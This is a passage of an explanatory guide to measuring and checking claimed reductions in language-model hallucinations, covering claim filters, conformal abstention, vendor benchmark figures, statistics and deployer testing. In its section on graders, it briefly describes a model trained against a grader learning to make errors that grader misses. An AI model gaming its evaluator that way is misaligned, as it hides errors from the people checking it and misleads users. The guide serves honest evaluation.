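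An empty output counts as error-free, because it contains no false claim. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter deleted everything about a Colombian high jumper and left only a suggestion to use a search engine. If 40% of outputs are empty and 80% count as error-free, only two thirds of the non-empty outputs are error-free. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many outputs are non-empty and how many of those are error-free.

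Their tests also support *MiniCheck*'s finding that a small verifier can do as well as a much larger model. Their verifier used less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Conformal abstention

For short questions, a filter can use the same approach to decide whether to deliver an answer at all. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's Gemini Pro. The model answered each question once, then ten more times, and reported how many of the ten answers matched the first. If too few matched, the filter replaced the first answer with "I don't know".

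The deployer sets a ceiling α on wrong answers as a share of all questions. It then chooses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

(wrong answers delivered + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

on n labelled questions. With 800 labelled questions and a ceiling of 10%, the filter may let through at most 79 wrong answers. On new questions of the same kind, the expected share of wrong answers is then no more than 10%. The lowest such cut-off also gives the fewest refusals.

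The table shows results for the largest labelled sets. The last column is calculated from the published rates. The task in each puzzle is to work out when someone could have visited a place, given where they were for the rest of the day.

| Questions | Ceiling | Declined | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable puzzles | 10% | 12% | 80% | 8% | 9% |
| Timetable puzzles | 5% | 33% | 63% | 4% | 5% |
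| Trivia | 20% | 12% | 74% | 14% | 16% |
| Trivia | 10% | 65% | 28% | 7% | 20% |

The filter met every ceiling. On the puzzles, the lower ceiling also made the remaining answers more reliable. On trivia, it removed more than six right answers for every wrong one, and the remaining answers were no more reliable than before. (The rise from 16% to 20% could be chance, since there were only 200 test questions.)

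These figures come from a version that weights each possible number of matches by the model's probability for it. When the researchers used a plain count of matches, the filter had to decline every trivia question to stay within the 10% ceiling. Presumably, too many wrong answers matched all ten repeats, so even the strictest cut-off would have let them through.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set the ceiling on the error rate over all questions because their method requires a rate that can only fall as the cut-off rises. The error rate on attempted questions can rise with the cut-off, so a deployer should check it separately.

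### Choosing the threshold by cost

A target such as 90% doesn't take into account how much a false claim costs or how much a true one is worth. Let c be the cost of delivering a false claim divided by the cost of deleting a true one. If a claim has probability p of being true, the filter should delete it when

p < c ÷ (c + 1).

If delivering a false claim is nine times as bad as deleting a true one, for example, the filter should delete claims that are less than 90% likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for benchmarks relates the penalty for wrong answers to the confidence threshold in the same way.

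The formula works only if the scores are well-calibrated probabilities. If they aren't, the deployer can label a sample of claims and count how many true and false ones each setting would delete. It should keep tightening the filter as long as doing so deletes fewer than c additional true claims for each additional false one. The table shows this comparison for the two models in the first example, using the original filter setting, a gentler one and a stricter one.

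| Setting | False claims deleted | True claims deleted | Best for the first model (50 false) when c is | Best for the better model (10 false) when c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | below 0.8 | below 4 |
| Gentle | 50% | 2% | 0.8 to 5 | 4 to 26 |
| Original | 80% | 10% | 5 to 38 | 26 to 198 |
| Strict | 90% | 30% | above 38 | above 198 |

A deployer that considers a false statement ten times as bad as losing a true one should use the original filter with the first model and the gentle filter with the better model. If it considers a false statement only three times as bad, it should turn the filter off when it moves to the better model.

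The ratio c can differ between claims in the same answer, such as a dose of medicine and a general remark about the illness. Cherian and colleagues suggest a stricter guarantee for high-stakes prompts and tolerate some errors where they do little harm, as in holiday suggestions. The ratio also depends on whether the filter deletes claims or flags them. When a true claim is flagged, the reader loses only the time to check it, so a deployer can flag claims that it wouldn't delete.

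If a single false claim spoils a whole answer, the deployer should apply the rule to whole answers instead of individual claims. Then p is the probability that the answer contains no error, and c is the harm from a flawed answer relative to the value of a sound one. The shingles answer, with its 63% guarantee, is worth delivering only if the harm from a flawed answer is less than 1.7 times the value of a sound one.

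## How to check a reported percentage reduction

A customer choosing between models often has only the developer's own figure for how far errors have fallen. Checking it takes some arithmetic and a close look at how the developer ran the test. The examples here come from OpenAI, which has published such figures for many of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.1.

### Find both error rates

A fall in errors can be expressed in two ways:

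relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate

absolute reduction = old rate − new rate

A fall in error rate from 20% to 10% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%. In 1,000 answers, the first means 100 fewer errors and the second means 10 fewer.

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's error rate on an "internal hallucination benchmark" as 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of the page to show that OpenAI changed both figures and then changed them back.

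| Version of the page (US Eastern time) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 9.4% | 2% | 79% | 7.4 points |
| 4 September | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |

The second version has the larger relative reduction but the smaller absolute one. On 1,000 prompts like those in the test, it implies 74 fewer errors, compared with 80 fewer in the first version. Mixing the versions would give misleading reductions of 84%, using Sol's rate from the first and Astra's from the second, or 55%, using the opposite combination. Anyone quoting a reduction should take both rates from the same version of the page and note the date.

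An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most test scores have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the saved version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. A few points hardly matter for a score of 60%, but Astra's error rate was only 4.2%, so a change of 2.2 points roughly halved it. Both models' error rates also fell at the same time by similar amounts, then returned to exactly their old values. That looks more like a change in something the two tests shared, such as the grader or the settings, than chance variation between runs.

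Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that OpenAI's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores moved just before a launch, but he wants developers to report what they changed. OpenAI has done this for other scores. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it reports that it corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test.

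Readers can sometimes work out an error rate that a developer hasn't published. If errors fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%, the old rate was about 22.3%. But a relative reduction alone isn't enough to work out either rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, but it gives neither rate. A hospital would need to know whether the rate fell from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, and both are 52.5% reductions.

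### Find out what the test counts as an error

It isn't clear what Astra's 66% refers to. The system card's section on hallucinations describes a factual accuracy test based on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. OpenAI measured how often an answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, but doesn't call this test the "internal hallucination benchmark".

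On its launch page, OpenAI lists that benchmark under alignment, next to tests of whether the model exceeds its permissions. It also reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities in one evaluation. That could well be the same test, since 12.2 ÷ 4.2 is 2.9. If so, the 66% is a reduction in false claims about what the model can do, such as "I can send that email for you", and is little evidence of whether Astra would name the right museum director.

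Some evidence supports the other reading. In October, OpenAI reported an error rate of 4.3% for a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on an internal benchmark of prompts that provoke errors. According to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*, OpenAI considers this nearly as good as Astra's result, which suggests that OpenAI tested both models on the same benchmark. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) describes Terra's gain as a reduction in factual errors. A customer who cares about factual accuracy would have to ask OpenAI which kind of error it counted.

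### Match the settings

Many current models let the user set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* gives Terra's results at two levels of effort. The old model's rate at maximum effort is calculated from the 18-point fall.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
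|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% | 69% | 36.9 points |
| Maximum | About 22.3% | 4.3% | 81% | 18 points |

The upgrade removes about twice as many errors at low effort as at maximum effort, although the relative reduction is larger at maximum effort. Switching the old model from low to maximum effort would by itself cut errors by about 58%. Moving from the old model at maximum effort to the new one at low effort would cut them by only about 25%. Comparing the old model at low effort with the new one at maximum effort would show a 92% reduction, but much of that would come from the effort setting.

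For Astra, OpenAI says that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", which for an error rate presumably means the lowest rate. The best effort setting may differ between the two models, and it may not be the one a customer pays for. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

Limits on time or length can matter just as much. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Sol scored 5.5% when it was stopped after 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times Sol's lower score but only a little more than three times its higher one.

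### Check the unit

OpenAI's 2025 announcement of GPT-5 included figures for both claims and answers. A chart from that launch, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, compares two GPT-5 models with two older ones on prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use. All four models could search the web. The changes in brackets are relative to the older model in the row above.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer |
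|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% (−26%) | 11.6% (−44%) | 5.9 (−13%) |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% (−65%) | 4.8% (−78%) | 7.2 (−6%) |

The reduction for gpt-5-main is 26% by claim and 44% by answer. The two differ partly because the by-answer figure includes only major errors. The published rates imply that gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim in every three answers, but fewer than one answer in 20 had a major error, so OpenAI must have classed most of the wrong claims as minor.

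Shorter answers also contributed to the reduction. From the chart, GPT-4o made about 1.0 wrong claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.63, a reduction of 38%. This is larger than the 26% fall in the share of claims that were wrong, because gpt-5-main made fewer claims overall. It also made 13% fewer correct claims. A developer should always publish the change in correct claims or, for short questions, the number the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made 65% fewer errors than o4-mini, but Kalai and colleagues also reported that it declined to answer about half of the questions.

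Longer answers can make a reduction in errors look smaller when it is measured per answer rather than per claim. karozieminski, who writes a Substack newsletter, reports from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.5 did about 23% better than GPT-5.4 on single claims but only 3% better on whole answers, because it put more claims into each one. If errors are rare and independent, the share of answers with an error is roughly the number of claims per answer multiplied by the error rate per claim. An answer with a 23% lower error rate per claim and about 26% more claims is therefore only about 3% less likely to contain an error (0.77 × 1.26 = 0.97).

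The newsletter describes GPT-5.5 as being "right more often" by 23%, which is probably a mistake. If GPT-5.4 was right 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would have to be right 111% of the time. A 23% reduction in wrong claims, which would lower the error rate from 10% to 7.7%, is far more plausible.

For GPT-5.5 Instant, "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" could describe a rate or a count. OpenAI also says it made this model's answers "tighter", and shorter answers would lower a count even if each claim were just as likely to be false. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August versions of that model, gives average answer lengths for health questions. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's on one test and 21% longer on another, which was designed around clinicians' work. The fall in false claims therefore probably didn't come from shorter answers, at least on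 medical prompts.

### Check which model is the baseline

The choice of baseline can matter a lot, as it does for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Aigazine reports the model's error rates from OpenAI's system card, along with those of the two previous versions.

| Baseline | Wrong claims, baseline → GPT-5.2 | Answers with a major error, baseline → GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% → 0.8% (−47%) | 8.8% → 5.8% (−34%) |
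| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% → 0.8% (−27%) | 7.3% → 5.8% (−21%) |

GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5, so some of GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 only reversed that decline. The second row is the relevant one for a customer who skipped GPT-5.1. Rounding also adds uncertainty when rates are this low. A published rate of 1.5% could be anything from 1.45% to 1.55%, and 0.8% could be anything from 0.75% to 0.85%, so the 47% reduction could be anything from 41% to 52%.

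GPT-5.2's error rates aren't comparable with those in the chart from GPT-5's launch. In that chart, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of its answers. In the later comparison, GPT-5 Thinking, presumably the same model, has rates of 1.1% and 7.3%, so the prompts, the grader or the settings must have changed. Measured against the launch chart, GPT-5.2 would appear to reduce the share of wrong claims by 82% but increase the share of answers with a major error by 21%.

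A model's immediate predecessor can be hard to identify. When OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it reported only "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5 on conversations flagged by users. In August, it reported that an updated Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, a different model built to answer quickly, on three sets of prompts. The update may have helped, but the baseline had also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Instant was itself compared with GPT-5.3 Instant because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

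### When the old model's failures choose the prompts

OpenAI has used conversations in which users flagged errors to test several models, including GPT-5.4, as DevStyler reports, and later GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and Astra. Such prompts are useful because they show where users had trouble. But if the prompts are chosen because the old model failed on them, the new model has an unfair advantage.

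Suppose a model has a 20% chance of making an error on each prompt, every time it runs. The developer tries 1,000 prompts, gets about 200 errors and keeps those 200 prompts as a test. The model has failed on all of them, so its recorded error rate is 100%. If the developer runs the same model on them again, it will make only about 40 errors. Its error rate seems to have fallen by 80%, though the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

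A new model with a 15% chance of error would make about 30 errors on the same test. Compared with the 200 recorded failures, that is an 85% reduction. The true reduction is 25%. The developer would find this by running both models again and comparing the new model's 30 errors with the old model's 40.

Real errors repeat more often than this. Suppose half of the 200 failures are misconceptions that the old model always repeats, and the other half each have a 20% chance of recurring. Rerunning the old model would then produce about 120 errors, an apparent reduction of 40% with no change to the model.

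Running the old model again fixes this problem, but testing only on prompts that the old model got wrong can still favor the new one. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 prompts wrong, and each model fails on the same prompts every time. Only 10 prompts are missed by both. The models are equally accurate, but on the 100 prompts that the old model gets wrong, the new one makes only 10 errors, an apparent reduction of 90%. If the developer had instead tested on the prompts that the new model gets wrong, the old model would have appeared to make 90% fewer errors.

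OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, but its warning doesn't cover the comparison between models. It does address that comparison for its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. It says GPT-5.6 Sol's lower scores on those tests are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. How much the flagged conversations favour Astra depends on which models produced them. The advantage could be large if many came from Sol, but is probably smaller if they all came from models older than Sol.

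Other results suggest that this kind of selection doesn't explain most of OpenAI's reported gains. If flagging had greatly inflated the results, the flagged conversations should have shown the largest reductions. In August, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, conversations that called for many facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Errors fell by roughly 60% on all three sets. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, errors fell by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by about 30% on the other two sets. For GPT-5.5 Instant, the reduction was also smaller on flagged conversations (37.3%) than on high-stakes prompts (52.5%). However, none of the August sets was a random sample, because OpenAI chose all three to be difficult.

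### Calculate how much could be chance

A confidence interval shows roughly how much the percentage might have differed with another sample of prompts. OpenAI hasn't published the number of prompts behind Astra's figures, but if there were 500, error rates of 12.2% and 4.2% would mean that Sol made 61 errors and Astra made 21.

The ratio of new errors to old is 21 ÷ 61, or 0.34. Its uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is approximately

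s = √(1/61 − 1/500 + 1/21 − 1/500) = 0.245.

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.245), which is about 1.62, gives a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.56. The reduction could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 79%. If the developer repeated the test many times with new random prompts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true reduction.

| Prompts (invented) | Errors, old → new | Relative reduction | 95% interval |
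|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 → 4 | 67% | 0% to 89% |
| 500 | 61 → 21 | 66% | 44% to 79% |
| 5,000 | 610 → 210 | 66% | 60% to 70% |

Reuel and Hardy's complaint about the missing number of test items matters because the strength of the evidence depends on that number. With 100 prompts, the test could barely rule out that the models were equally accurate, but with 5,000, a customer could rely on a reduction of at least 60% on prompts of this kind.

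The number of errors affects the interval far more than the number of prompts. In an appendix to the Astra system card, OpenAI reports results for another model, GPT-6 Sol, on 50,319 simulated coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 42 of them, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gives as a 36% reduction. The same formula works for misbehaviour as for factual errors, and here it gives an interval from about 6% to 57%.

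The interval accounts only for chance, not for a biased choice of prompts, a changed setting or a grader's mistakes. It also assumes that the developer ran the test once. Reuel and Hardy told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score. Suppose Astra's true error rate on 500 prompts is 4.2% and its errors vary independently from run to run. The best of five runs would show an error rate of about 3.2% on average, which would raise the reported reduction from 66% to 74%. Forlini's account doesn't prove that OpenAI did this with the hallucination figures.

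A developer that makes many comparisons will also find some improvements by chance. In the original system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested for changes in several kinds of misbehaviour. Each test had a 10% chance of a false alarm, and OpenAI stated that it hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. With ten independent comparisons and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

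### Pair the answers

The formula above treats the two models' results as coming from separate sets of prompts. If both models answered the same prompts, as they usually do, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. This makes small improvements much easier to detect because it removes the variation caused by some prompts being hard for every model.

Suppose the old model makes 61 errors on 500 prompts and the new one makes 50, a reduction of 18%. The formula for separate samples gives an interval from a 42% reduction to a 17% increase, so the change could easily be chance. The paired results show more:

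| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 434 | 5 |
| **Old model wrong** | 16 | 45 |

The models differed on only 21 prompts, and the new one did better on 16 of them. If they were equally accurate, each model would be equally likely to do better on any of those prompts, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 would happen only about 3% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

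For paired answers, the uncertainty of the ratio is

s = √[(16 + 5) ÷ (61 × 50)] = 0.083,

which gives an interval from about 4% to 30%. The improvement is probably real, though it may be small. Outsiders can't do this calculation from two percentages, so a developer should publish either the paired counts or the interval.

### Look for contamination

Contamination means that the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. The model can then answer those questions correctly without having become more accurate on others. The risk is higher for public benchmarks because developers collect training text from the web, which may include the answers.

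Contamination exaggerates a reduction when the new model was trained on more of the test questions than the old one was. The best check is to write new questions of the same kind and keep them private. If errors fell by 60% on the public questions but only 20% on the new ones, the public result is probably misleading. Artificial Analysis ran a similar check with AA-Omniscience's private questions.

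OpenAI took a similar precaution in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but the company worried that some of those flaws were in the model's training data. It therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39%. Contamination may account for only part of this gap, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored much lower than Astra on both tests, with 78.5% on ExploitBench and 5.5% on the newer one, so contamination can't explain all of Astra's improvement.

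New questions are harder to write for facts, because a model without search can't know about anything that happened after its training text ends. The new questions therefore have to ask about older facts. A developer might also use the same user-flagged conversations both to correct the model and to test it, so it should set some aside for testing before training starts. OpenAI did something similar in its jailbreak tests, where half of the prompts came from an attacking model that it hadn't used to produce training data.

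### Check whether the grader also trained the model

If the grader that scores the final test also supplied the reward in training, the model may have learned to write errors that this grader misses. Suppose a model gets 10% of claims wrong and the grader catches 90% of those, so the measured error rate is 9%. Training against the grader lowers the true rate to 8%, but the grader now catches only 60% of the errors, because the model has learned to make more of the kind that the grader misses. The measured rate is 4.8%. The developer reports a reduction of 47%, when the true reduction is 20%. (The example leaves out true claims that the grader wrongly flags.)

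In a milder case, Tian and colleagues found that human checks showed a smaller reduction than the automated score they had trained on. Using a different grader model from the one used in training gives a better check, but it may miss some of the same errors. People with access to sources should therefore check a sample of answers from the two models being compared, without knowing which model wrote each answer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used a grader model with web access, which should catch many errors that a grader relying on memory would miss. Customers would still need to know whether a similar grader supplied the training rewards.

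### A checklist

1. **Rates.** Get the old and new error rates from the same version of the same document, then calculate the relative and absolute reductions. If the developer gives only a relative reduction, ask for the rates.
2. **Errors.** Find out whether the test counts false claims about the world, departures from a document, or a model's false claims about itself, and whether it leaves out minor errors.
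3. **Settings.** Make sure both models had the same reasoning effort, search tools and time limits, and that these match the intended use.
4. **Unit.** Look for the rate per claim and the rate per answer, and check whether answers became longer or shorter.
5. **Losses.** Compare the number of correct claims or answers before and after, and the number of questions declined.
6. **Baseline.** Recalculate the reduction against the model currently in use, if the same test includes it.
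7. **Prompts.** Ask who chose them and whether the old model's failures influenced the choice. If so, give more weight to results on other prompts.
8. **Chance.** Find the number of prompts and calculate an interval, using paired answers where possible. Ask how many times the developer ran the test and which run it reported.
9. **Training data.** Look for a result on private questions that the developer wrote or set aside before training.
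10. **Grader.** Check that the grader didn't supply the training reward, and that people have checked a sample of its decisions for both models.

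## How to test whether a reduction holds in the deployer's own use

Even a carefully measured reduction in errors applies only to the prompts and settings tested. A deployer's users ask other things, and the error rate on their requests may be many times higher than the published one. To find out how far errors have fallen in its own use, the deployer has to run the old and new systems on its users' requests.

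### Error rates in law, research and news

LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three such tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong, and they graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said.

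Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers. Of the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated in 33% and Ask Practical Law AI in close to 17%. But 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete, and it gave nearly as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval, so the reduction was real but much smaller than advertised.

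LexisNexis's claim could be true in a narrow sense, because its links did lead to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool several times described a ruling as the opposite of what the court had held. It also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing them, possibly because the product suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. Such a filter removes the citation but leaves the false statement, which is then harder to check.

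These results are for the products of early 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reuses many of the legal questions in a benchmark for general-purpose models. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

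Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources. A grader model then looks up each source, reads the full text where it can, and checks that the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as an error, even if it is true. A programming answer fails as a whole if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average error rate in the test, 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%, higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's 53.8%. The effect of search varied greatly between subjects.

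| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% (−26%) | 33.5% → 35.6% (+6%) |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% (−65%) | 75.3% → 52.6% (−30%) |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% (−66%) | 74.0% → 48.8% (−34%) |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% (+13%) | 32.2% → 15.8% (−51%) |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% (−50%) | 53.8% → 38.2% (−29%) |

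The two increases are small enough to be due to chance. But a law firm that expected the average reduction of 50% from Claude's search would have got about half that reduction on these questions.

Search helped the models find real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with false references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the second fall as much smaller, which is true of the relative reduction (65% against 82%) but not of the fall in percentage points. The difference is clearer with GPT-5.2 Thinking, whose false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% while unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A user who only checked that the links worked would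 have missed most of the remaining errors.

These rates don't describe ordinary use either, since Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects and simulated the users. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a small check on 10 answers, the grader agreed with people on 88% of its decisions about content, while two people agreed with each other on 93%. Still, the choice of test matters a great deal. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have error rates as low as about 1% on LongFact without browsing, whereas GPT-5 Thinking had an error rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. The demand for citations probably explains part of that gap.

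AI assistants also did badly on questions about the news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a study led by the BBC. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers from assistants including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pew Research Center reports that 81% of the answers had some problem.

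The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, but many of those issues weren't false statements. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* gives 31% for serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% for hallucinated details and outdated information. The 20% figure is closer to a factual error rate. For example, DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the study, reported that one assistant named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

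Error rates on Vectara's leaderboard in August 2025 were about 1% to 5% of summaries, much lower than in the EBU and BBC study, probably in part because a news assistant has to find current articles before summarising them. The EBU and BBC designed their study partly to find out whether assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test.

### Why a reduction may not carry over

The same upgrade can help much more in one subject than another. OpenAI's own figures imply that GPT-5.2 Thinking made 27% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5 Thinking. On HalluHard without search, the reduction was 29% in law, 22% in programming, 14% for research papers and 12% for medical guidelines. A law firm would have seen roughly the advertised improvement and a hospital less than half of it, although HalluHard also differs from OpenAI's test in other ways.

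Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some little-known and others invented. The models tended to decline the questions about invented works but guess at the ones about little-known works, perhaps because they had seen just enough about those to attempt an answer. A developer who tests a model on invented names could therefore measure a large reduction in errors that hardly helps a deployer whose customers ask about real but little-known products.

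A test made up of single questions would miss changes in the error rate over a conversation. In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, errors became more common with each turn. The model's earlier answers remain in its input, and between 3% and 20% of the false references in first answers appeared again later. In programming, errors became less common because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

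A model that makes fewer errors when answering from memory may not make fewer when answering from supplied documents, as happened when Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests with documents can also become too easy. Vectara replaced its document set partly because the best models had bunched together at the top of the leaderboard. Two models with almost equal scores on short, simple documents might differ a lot on a 60-page contract.

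The EBU study found problems in every language it covered, but it didn't test whether an improvement in one language appears in others. If a developer trained and tested a model in English, a company with mostly Polish customers has no evidence yet that its own error rate fell.

The supplier may also change the system after the test. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, filters that screen for misuse. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that scores measured with the classifiers on may stop applying, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Testing with the classifiers off doesn't avoid the problem, because the public can't use that version.

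### How to sample real requests

The deployer should sort its recent requests by type and draw some from each type at random. Suppose an insurer's chatbot handles three types of request, with these invented error rates before and after an upgrade:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about insurance | 70% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Questions about the customer's own policy | 20% | 5% | 5% |
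| Questions about disputed claims | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| All requests | 100% | 2.7% | 2.15% |

The developer tested general questions and truthfully reported a 50% reduction in errors. The insurer's reduction is only 20%, because most of its errors come from other types of question.

The overall rate is the sum, over all types, of

share of traffic × error rate for that type.

If the insurer grades equal numbers of each type, it has to apply these weights afterwards. A simple average of the three rates would give 5.3% for the old system and 4.5% for the new one, about twice the true rates.

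The insurer has to draw the requests at random within each type. Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample, because customers complain only about errors they notice, and they can't complain about errors the new system hasn't made yet. The sample should cover several weeks, so that one unusual event doesn't dominate it. The insurer also has to remove personal details, or make sure it is allowed to show them to the graders and the new supplier. It shouldn't use the same requests to fine-tune the model or set the filter's threshold.

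Each sampled request should include everything the old system received, such as earlier turns and attached documents. Long conversations are harder to reproduce because the user's later questions depended on the old system's answers. The simplest solution is to give both systems the recorded conversation up to a randomly chosen question and grade only the next answer. But the new system's input then contains the old one's mistakes, which it may repeat. A model can instead play the user, as in HalluHard. Each system then has its own conversation, but the simulated user may not behave like a real one.

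### How to run and grade the comparison

Both systems should answer the same prompts within the same few days, since search results change. The deployer should test the complete product with its usual instructions, documents, search tools, filter and reasoning effort. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so more effort didn't always help. The deployer should record the date and the exact version of everything it tested.

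People who know the subject should then grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. To make this possible, the deployer can shuffle the answers and remove system names and obvious formatting differences. Graders need reliable sources and written rules, for example on whether an out-of-date figure counts as an error. They should mark each answer as correct, wrong or declined, and note how serious each error is.

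A second person should grade some of the answers independently. Magesh and colleagues gave 48 answers to an additional grader who had only the written rules, not the original grades. The two graders agreed on 85% of the answers. If agreement is much lower than that, the deployer probably needs clearer rules before it can trust a small difference between the systems.

The deployer can then compare the results prompt by prompt and calculate an interval for the reduction. It should repeat the test whenever the model, filter, instructions or document collection changes, and periodically even when no one has announced a change. Reusing some prompts makes the tests easier to compare, while new prompts show whether users have started to ask different things. If the supplier offers fixed model versions, the deployer can keep using the old version until the new one has passed.

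### How many answers to grade

Finding no errors doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A deployer that finds no errors in 300 answers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When n answers contain no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so for 100 answers it is about 3%. A single error in 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6%.

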